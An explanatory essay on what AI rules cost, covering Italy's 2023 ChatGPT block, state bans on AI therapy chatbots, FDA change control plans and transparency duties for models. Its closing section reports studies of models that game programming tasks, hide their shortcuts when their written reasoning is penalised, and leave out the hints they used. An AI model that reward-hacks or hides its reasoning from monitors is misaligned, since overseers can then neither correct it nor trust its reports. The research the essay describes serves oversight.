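When a rule keeps a product off the market, the people it would have helped usually never find out, so lost benefits can be as hard to notice as unreported harms. Researchers can estimate the loss when a rule takes away something people already use, as Italy's block on ChatGPT did in 2023, or when a trial has shown what a forbidden product can do. Illinois's 2025 ban on AI therapy is close to the second case.

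### Four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. The authority objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. It also complained that OpenAI had not told people about the collection, that ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and that nothing kept out children under 13.

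In April the authority listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and base that use on consent or legitimate interest. It also had to ask users' ages, let people object to the use of their data for training, and give them a way to have false statements about themselves corrected or deleted. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Most of these conditions concerned OpenAI's handling of data, so the case is better evidence of the harm a sudden block causes than of what happens when lawmakers fail to foresee a model's behaviour.

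Programmers are a convenient group for measuring the ban's effect on productivity because GitHub, where they store and share code, timestamps their public work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that the Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban.

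In that figure, "output" meant only releases, which are finished versions of software that other people can download. On an average day, 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organisation made a release, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same users' activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation. The effect on releases had disappeared by the third working day.

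The two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. It found no significant change in overall output, although Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks).

Among less experienced users, meaning those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, the ban raised the share who did some productive work on a given day by about two percentage points, from about 23%. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. These programmers may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes that they could not spot, but Kreitmeir and Raschky concede that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

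Four days is a short period for measuring the effect of losing a tool, especially just before Easter. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it, and compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all. Productivity, measured by the number of new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban and recovered afterwards. Developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%.

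Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found the opposite. The longer study is the better guide to the total loss of productivity, since programmers may need more than four days to run out of work they can do without help. But the disagreement over novices remains unexplained, and both studies count actions on a website, which may be a poor measure of the software's value.

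A 6.4% loss over four weeks comes to about a quarter of a week's work, or 0.5% of a year's output. At that rate, a permanent ban would have reduced output by 6.4% every year, and probably by more as the models improved. Losing ChatGPT may also have had a larger effect than either study could detect, because many Italians got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, both of which can hide a user's location. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, also remained available throughout.

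Neither study tried to estimate the value of what Italians gained, such as the right to keep their data out of training. Jeremy Bertomeu of Washington University's Olin business school complained in the school's *A cautionary tale* (2023) that the authority had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials". His criticism of the procedure is fair. The authority could have set the same conditions with a deadline and left the service running, though OpenAI would then have had less reason to hurry.

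### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as any service provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health".

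Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it writes. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy are exempt.

According to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by the maker of a mental health app, Rhode Island and Vermont have followed Illinois closely, while other states have chosen narrower rules.

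| State | What the law prohibits | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | $10,000 |
| Nevada | Presenting an AI as a therapist, or offering one programmed to do a therapist's work | $15,000 |
| Tennessee | Advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |
| Utah | Selling what users type; chatbots are legal if they disclose that they are AI | $2,500 |

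By November 2026, seven states, including Colorado and Maine, had some kind of ban on AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). California's legislature also passed a bill against AI therapy, by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

The best-known evidence that these bans could deprive patients of something useful is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019 and had trained on conversations written to follow established methods of psychotherapy. The trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, randomly assigned 106 adults to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. All had depression, an anxiety disorder or an eating disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The chatbot sent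 its users prompts for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. On average, they spent about six hours with it.

After eight weeks of using the chatbot Therabot, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those with eating problems. These figures compare users' symptoms with those they had at the start, and people often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. On a 27-point depression questionnaire, scores fell by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 on the waiting list. The difference of 3.7 points is a better estimate of the benefit, but it may still be too high because people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated.

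The result is still impressive for a program that patients can use at any hour. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, says that for every available provider in the United States there are on average 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone. Almost three quarters of the Therabot users were receiving no other treatment. For people like them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often no care, so the waiting list is a more relevant comparison than it might seem.

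But this trial tested one chatbot under supervision. The researchers evaluated its conversations and were ready to step in if a participant was in danger or the software gave a bad answer. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". The team also wrote in the published paper that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

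The trial was also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. Even if none of the 106 users had been seriously harmed, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of such harm at 2.8%, or 28,000 people per million.

In a more recent trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no intervention for three weeks, and analysed 147 of them. Both chatbots reduced scores on one depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no intervention. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression, and the two did not differ significantly.

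This is some evidence that a general chatbot can help, but it does not establish that ChatGPT is as good as a purpose-built product. The trial was a pilot, too small to detect a modest difference, and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The researchers also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the trial largely left out the people most likely to be harmed.

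Legislators had different evidence. In California, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) describes concerns about chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors and psychologists. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) refers to "tragic outcomes" after companion chatbots purported to give therapeutic advice. Illinois gave similar reasons for its law, including young people's use of chatbots, but Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the law was also designed to protect the jobs of the state's "qualified behavioral health providers".

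The reports of harm are a much better reason to ban false claims to be a therapist than to ban a tested product. Illinois may even be giving companies the wrong incentives. A company that runs trials and says its chatbot treats depression is plainly breaking the law, while the maker of a general chatbot who makes no such claim has a good argument that it is not offering therapy, whatever users discuss with the chatbot. People can still talk to ChatGPT about depression. But a therapist in Illinois cannot supervise patients' conversations with something like Therabot, because the Act forbids therapists to let AI communicate with clients in that way.

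How much these people lose from the ban depends on what they do instead, which is harder to find out than what Italian programmers did. Some will see a therapist, and some will go without help. Others will use a general chatbot, so the ban may have moved them from a tested product to an untested one.

### Medical software that changes after approval

Trials are also limited because the product may change after they finish. Researchers tested Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, when it gave only answers people had written in advance. The company that ran it later added generative AI. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took Tessa offline after a user reported that it had given her weight-loss advice.

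Under American law, the maker of a medical device must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works well for a hip implant, which stays the same for years, but badly for software that improves whenever its maker retrains it on more data. If a company retrained its software every three months and each review took three months, patients would always be using an old version.

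The FDA outlined a solution in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

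- a description of the specific changes that the maker intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

The maker of software that looks for skin cancer in photographs taken with one kind of camera might plan to extend it to two other kinds. The plan would specify which new images the maker will use for training, require a separate set of test images from several clinics, and set a minimum share of cancers that the new version must detect. It would authorise the maker to release the new version at once, but only if that version passed the test. A plan can also cover software that updates itself automatically.

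*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the changes in a predetermined change control plan must stay within the device's intended use, so a plan could not turn a skin cancer detector into a therapist. Regulators in other countries are also considering such plans. In September 2025, a working group of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published draft principles, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

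These plans are a good answer to the complaint that rules stop a technology from changing, although the FDA took more than five years to go from its first proposal to final guidance. They help less with generative models. A skin cancer detector performs one task, and its maker can measure how well each version performs it. A chatbot's maker could promise that each new version will pass a test of how it responds to suicidal users, but a new version might pass and still behave worse on something the test left out, just as training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its answers about marriage.

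Many makers of medical chatbots also build on another company's model, and may not know exactly what changes when that company updates it. They can keep using a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers it, but then patients miss the improvements the plan was supposed to deliver.

The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health by November 2025, when its advisers met to discuss such products. A company that wants to sell a product like Therabot as a treatment for depression therefore has no earlier example to follow. It can still submit its trial results to the FDA, whereas Illinois has no equivalent process.

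### The man with the red flag

In *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (AEI, 2025), Howell compares AI rules with Britain's red flag law, the Locomotives Act of 1865. The law required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of a vehicle, so no vehicle could go faster than a person on foot. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1896. Howell finds three faults with the law: it deprived people of faster travel; it guarded against a danger that came mainly from horses, which can bolt; and it taught people to expect slow vehicles, so many more were hurt when the rule ended and vehicles sped up.

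Britain's red flag law shows that a safety rule can remain in force long after the machines have changed. When the law passed in 1865, the vehicles on British roads were mostly heavy steam engines for hauling loads, and Karl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886. A walking escort made more sense for a steam engine that weighed several tons and shared a narrow road with horses than it did for later cars. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878 and shortened the escort's distance ahead of the vehicle to 20 yards, but it kept the escort and the low speed limits until 1896. Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 and repealed it two years later.

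The third fault is the most interesting for AI, since people who use only restricted chatbots may not learn to be careful with unrestricted ones. But Howell gives no figures for the increase in injuries. More people would have been hurt after 1896 anyway, because there were more cars and they went faster. To separate that from the effect of the old law, one would have to compare injuries per vehicle in Britain with those in a country that had never required an escort.

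The Victorians' rule for cars was a bad one, but the danger was real and later governments needed better rules to address it. Britain abolished its general speed limit for cars in 1930. In 1934 more than 7,000 people died on its roads, and the following year the government introduced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas and a compulsory driving test.

Most importantly, people in 1865 knew that a locomotive could hit pedestrians or frighten horses. Parliament understood the danger but gave it too much weight, so the case is not evidence that rules fail when behaviour is unpredictable. Howell's article also names no AI application that a current rule has blocked. Illinois's ban on AI therapy would have been a closer match than most, since it applies a licensing system designed for people to a machine that can never hold a licence.

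### Benefits that never arrive

When a chatbot harms someone, there is often an identifiable victim and a transcript, and sometimes a lawsuit. If a rule keeps a good chatbot from a thousand people with depression, some of them stay ill who would otherwise have recovered, but nobody can tell which ones. Officials therefore hear much more from people harmed by products they allowed than from people who needed products they blocked, which probably makes them too cautious. Companies push officials to be less cautious. They have every reason to exaggerate the harm a rule does, and they know more than anyone else about the products they have shelved.

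The effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban was unusually easy to measure, because the ban began suddenly, programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, and GitHub recorded programmers' activity. Published estimates of the loss still vary widely, from half of all releases for two days, to 6.4% for four weeks, to no overall loss. An estimate for a product that never reached the market would rest on much weaker evidence.

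A rule that delays a product does much less damage than one that stops it for good. Suppose a therapy chatbot would help 10,000 people a year for ten years, until something better replaces it. If the replacement date stays the same, a one-year delay means that 10,000 people miss out on that help, while a permanent ban means that 100,000 do. If the delay lets the maker find a fault that would have harmed 500 people a year, it also prevents up to 5,000 cases of harm over the decade. The delay might then be worthwhile, depending on how serious the harm is. For an individual patient, though, a delay can be as bad as a ban, because someone who is suicidal this winter gains nothing from a product that arrives next year.

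Most of the clear cases in Europe have been delays. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after talks with Ireland's data protection regulator. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks. In both cases the company could find out what the regulator wanted and provide it. The Illinois Act sets no conditions that a company could meet in this way, has no expiry date and makes no exception for a chatbot that has done well in trials. A company with better evidence therefore still cannot offer its product there unless the legislature changes the law.

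## Do transparency requirements push developers towards less accurate models?

Critics fear that transparency laws will make products worse by pushing developers to replace accurate black-box models, which are too complex for people to follow, with simpler models that predict less well. Whether that happens depends on what the law requires, because people use "transparency" for at least four different duties.

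| Duty | What the developer or user of a model must do | Effect on the choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish facts about the model, such as the sources of its training data | None directly |
| Explanation | Tell people why a decision about them went the way it did | Depends on how full the explanation must be |
| Readability | Use a model simple enough for a person to read its whole decision rule | Rules out black boxes |
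| Legible reasoning | Keep a language model's written reasoning in a form that people can follow | Limits how developers train the model |

### Publishing facts about a model

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, and the EU's AI Act requires one from providers of general-purpose models. Developers can write such a summary for any kind of model, so neither requirement gives them a direct reason to choose a simpler model.

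Transparency requirements could also lower accuracy indirectly. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books may face a lawsuit, and could avoid the risk by leaving the books out. In 2025 Kandpal and colleagues trained language models with 7 billion parameters on only public-domain and openly licensed text. The models did about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which were trained with similar amounts of compute, but not as well as newer models trained on far more text. A developer at the frontier might therefore lose some accuracy by leaving the books out, though the cause would be copyright law, which the summary only makes easier to enforce.

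Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, worry more that disclosure laws will achieve very little. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book cannot find out from a summary of sources. The novelist would need a way to search the training data, which no current policy requires developers to provide.

Enforcement is also weak in California. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that complies fully may be handing evidence to copyright owners, who can demand much more than those penalties. Outsiders have trouble catching a false summary, because a model can learn from a text without repeating it. Shen and colleagues contrast these summaries with food labels, which officials can check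 in a laboratory. When the FDA sampled products at random in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content.

Even an accurate summary of a model's training data may have no effect, because if every good model was trained on most of the internet, a customer who objects to that has no good alternative.

Publishing the model itself would reveal less than people might expect. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, points out that a variable that looks neutral can stand in for race or sex, while one that looks discriminatory may be included to correct a bias in the training data. Someone who compared two models by their variables could easily prefer the less fair one.

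### The woman refused a €10 phone contract

The duty to explain a decision is older and has more force. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but that person can then contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

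In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain its scores by leaving the final decision to its client.

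In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court said what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that she needed the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

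The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result. The court also held that a complex formula would not satisfy that right, because most people could not understand it, and that the company did not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. But the company had to explain the calculation, however complex it was. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

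The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. A company can do that with any model it can run, however complex. Suppose a lender approves people whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%, and its model gives an applicant 81%. The lender reruns the model, changing one fact each time. With one fewer missed payment the prediction is 84%, and with a lower credit card balance it is 86%. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that the lower balance would have been enough.

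This kind of explanation gives people limited protection. The lender may have several true explanations and choose the least embarrassing one, and the applicant does not learn how the model treats anyone else. But the lender can give such an explanation without replacing an accurate model.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, argues that the right to an explanation is workable only with models that people can interpret, and that the law should limit fully automated decisions to those models. The reason is that tools that explain a black box after the fact, such as SHAP, which estimates how much each variable contributed to a score, only approximate what the model did. This is a good objection to approximate summaries, but it is weaker against a statement that a lower balance would have changed the result, because a regulator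 can check that exactly by running the model.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems the right to ask the organisation using the system for an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank could explain both without being able to describe every step of the model's calculation.

Article 13 of the Act comes closer to requiring readable models, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. But most of the article concerns the instructions that come with the system, which must include its level of accuracy and known limits, and Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider with a complex model and good documentation should therefore be able to comply. No court can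 rule on this before these duties start to apply in December 2027.

### What American lenders must tell people they turn down

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required lenders in the United States to state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the Bureau advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

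A lender can use a black-box model under this rule, provided it can identify the factors that mattered most. That can be difficult when a model combines hundreds of variables that affect one another, because two reasonable methods may produce different lists of the top four factors. The rule therefore gives lenders some reason to prefer models whose main factors are easy to identify, but it does not require them to use a model that anyone can understand.

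The CFPB used to press this point harder. In 2022 it warned that a lender could not excuse itself by claiming its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. A year later, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, it told lenders using AI not to tick a standard reason on a form if it did not fit the case. It withdrew both documents, along with dozens of others, in May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau described the guidance as non-binding and announced that it would enforce only what statutes require it to. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, but they have less reason to fear an inspection.

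The Bureau has also narrowed the law on lending discrimination. A rule that took effect in July 2026 removed all of Regulation B's references to disparate impact (harm to one group from a practice that looks neutral), according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Two civil rights and community groups sued over the change in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

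Other American regulators are still discussing the problem. In November the Federal Reserve warned that records of rent and employment can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The same month the campaign group Better Markets complained that guidance from the OCC, another bank regulator, ignored the risks of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*.

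### What a very simple credit score costs

None of these laws requires lenders to use a readable model, but some people want a law that does. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) estimated the possible downside of such a requirement. They took the credit records of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012 and used over 200,000 of them to train models that predict who will repay. The complex model could draw on 518 variables and used boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables.

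The researchers imagined a regulator that wants the average score of minority applicants to be closer to that of others. (They inferred who belonged to a minority from names and addresses.) The regulator cannot read the complex model, so it asks for a short description, a linear regression of the model's scores on five variables. It then fixes the regression's five coefficients and leaves the lender free to choose everything else.

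They tried two ways of choosing the five variables. A general explanation uses the variables that best predict repayment. A targeted one uses those that best distinguish minority applicants from the rest, so that the regulator's few controls address its concern. The table shows how each model performed on borrowers not in its training data. The approval gap is the difference in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants when the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default).

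| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

According to the paper's introduction, the simple model reduced the gap *by* only 1.0 point, but the detailed results show the gap falling *to* 1.0 or 1.8 points. The simple model therefore improved fairness more than the introduction suggests. The complex model with a targeted explanation still did better on both measures.

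The lender's simple model had 18% more error than the unrestricted complex one. The targeted explanation raised the error by 10%, so more than half of the accuracy lost with the simple model would also be lost under the better rule. That part of the loss is necessary to close the gap.

In a second test, the regulator worried about risky lending in a recession. Under ordinary economic conditions, the unrestricted complex model approved 53% of the applicants who would default, while the lender's simple model approved 63%. The simple model also rejected slightly more of the applicants who would have repaid.

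Blattner and colleagues also worked out when a regulator should insist on simplicity. Let f be the scoring rule the lender would like to use and g the one the regulator would like. A description in five variables, x, misses part of any complicated rule, and two quantities measure how much:

D = the smallest average of (f − g − β·x)²

S = the smallest average of (g − β·x)²

In each case, β is the set of coefficients that minimizes the average. D is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the description does not capture, and S is the part of the regulator's ideal rule that a simple model cannot reproduce. The regulator should allow the complex model whenever D is smaller than S.

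Suppose the two agree about everything except how heavily to count missed payments. One coefficient captures the whole disagreement, so D is zero, and requiring a simple model only reduces accuracy. But if the lender's bad incentives affect hundreds of variables in ways that no short description reveals, and a good scoring rule is nearly linear, then S is smaller than D and requiring a simple model is better.

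This condition assumes that the regulator knows the statistics of the data as well as the lender does, which real regulators rarely would. The less they know about these statistics, the harder it is to decide which coefficients to fix. The model also focuses on what a regulator needs to know, so it offers little guidance on what a rejected applicant is owed.

### A discount policy in one sentence

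Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured the cost of an even stricter standard, which requires that a shop assistant be able to state the whole rule to a customer in one sentence. The data came from a 2003 trial in which a retailer randomly chose which of 176,961 households to send a $10 discount. The most profitable three-clause rule Zhang found sends the discount to customers who spent a lot at Christmas but not in spring, and to those who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

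The one-sentence rule earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the best black box, but 38 cents more than sending the discount to everyone. It therefore captured about 62% of the 61 cents per customer that the best black box gained by choosing who received the discount.

These figures measure profit, which can move differently from accuracy. Better predictions about some customers add nothing to profit if the retailer would treat those customers the same way anyway. The figures also rest on a demanding reading of European law. Zhang assumes that the explanation must be identical to the rule in use, whereas the CJEU accepted that a less exact explanation might be enough. Missing a $10 discount is also probably not a "similarly significant" effect, so Article 22 may not apply to it. Zhang calculates that a firm with 10 million customers would lose $2.3 million a month by complying and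 might prefer to risk a fine, but most firms sending coupons do not have to choose between the two.

A simple rule built directly from the data earned more than one made by training a black-box model and then simplifying it, a finding that is useful whatever the law requires.

### The case that there is no trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of missed payments. When such data is carefully prepared, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

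Rudin's explanation is that a dataset usually permits many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. This is most plausible when chance strongly affects the outcome. Whether someone commits another crime depends on events that no questionnaire records, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and making a model more complex does little to improve its accuracy.

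Rudin's main example is COMPAS, an algorithm that courts have used to predict reoffending. A three-line rule produced by Rudin's group, using only age, sex and previous offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County records. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that a linear model with two variables, age and number of previous convictions, could also match COMPAS.

Rudin also objects to explaining black boxes at all. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong for one person in ten, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

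In the strongest practical example, researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a readable model trained on the same records had learned that asthma patients were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The researchers could fix the asthma rule in the readable model, but they could not tell what similar mistakes the neural network might contain, so they decided not to use it on patients.

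Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with records of about 14,000 patients. Their model adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, asthma) + …

A doctor can look at each curve, see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and correct the error. The readable model had a 0.858 probability of rating a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a common black-box method, and 0.843 for ordinary logistic regression.

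The readable model was slightly more accurate here, but the asthma curve is the more important result. Correcting it would make the model safer to use but lower its score on the old records, in which asthma patients did survive more often. A developer that chose the model with the highest measured accuracy would therefore have kept the dangerous mistake.

Larger comparisons support Rudin too. In 2024 Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model, the family that includes Caruana's, against seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box predictions about home loans. Rudin's team found that readable models were within one percentage point of the black boxes in accuracy, and entered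 a readable model instead.

This result differs from the 18% increase in error in the credit card study, but the two comparisons used different models and data. FICO's dataset had 23 variables and about 10,000 borrowers. Blattner and colleagues had 518 variables and a much larger sample, which gives a complex method more real patterns to find. They also limited the simple model to five variables and straight-line relationships. An additive model with 30 variables would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

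The loss of accuracy therefore depends on who has to be able to read the model. A doctor can study dozens of curves in an afternoon, but a patient or loan applicant probably cannot. Requiring models that any customer can follow is likely to lead to the larger losses. If legislators only require that an expert be able to inspect the model for mistakes like the asthma rule, the loss on ordinary tabular data may be close to zero.

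### Language models have no readable substitute

A bank can train a black-box model and an additive model on the same loans and compare them, but a chatbot's developer has no interpretable model to compare against. No three-line rule or set of curves can write a letter, translate it and answer questions about it. A token such as "bank" also lacks the fixed meaning of a variable such as age or income, so Rudin's condition that the inputs be meaningful does not hold. A law that required generative models to be fully interpretable would in practice ban them.

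Researchers have tried to make language models easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each part of the network connected to only a few others. They could then isolate the circuits responsible for particular tasks. One circuit determined whether a string in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and it was small enough to draw and follow by hand. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss.

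These sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to accept a weaker model. Under the invented scaling law used earlier for forecasting, cutting effective compute by a factor of 100 would raise the loss from 2.33 to 2.49. Better methods and specialised chips may reduce the compute needed, and the sparse models were research tools that nobody proposed as products. But they are a fair indication of what it would take today to follow a language model's calculations in detail.

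Developers lose less accuracy when they make a model only partly understandable. Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters released by Guide Labs in February 2026, passes its predictions through a layer of concepts that people can name. A user can see which concepts contributed to a word and strengthen or weaken some of them. Guide Labs reports results close to those of models trained on two to seven times as much data. These comparisons are only rough evidence of how the design affects accuracy, because the models also differ in their data and training. The layer shows which concepts were active but does not fully explain why the rest of the network activated them.

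A bank that uses a language model to assess applicants could not meet a rule requiring readable models by switching to a better-behaved language model. It would have to go back to an ordinary credit score, which might be no less accurate for that task. But the bank would lose the ability to do work that older models cannot do, such as reading an applicant's letter about a period of illness.

### Reasoning that people can read

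Most leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers a different kind of transparency. In March 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect cheating by another on programming tasks. In one test, a monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

However, a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions together with hints at the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. A person who relied on the written reasoning would often have got the wrong explanation.

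None of the laws described above requires developers to keep this reasoning legible. Holding developers responsible for any improper reasoning their models write would be an obvious but bad way to require it, because developers would then have a reason to train the models not to write such reasoning.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that in one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In earlier experiments by Baker and colleagues, models penalised for writing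 about cheating likewise learned to cheat without writing about it.

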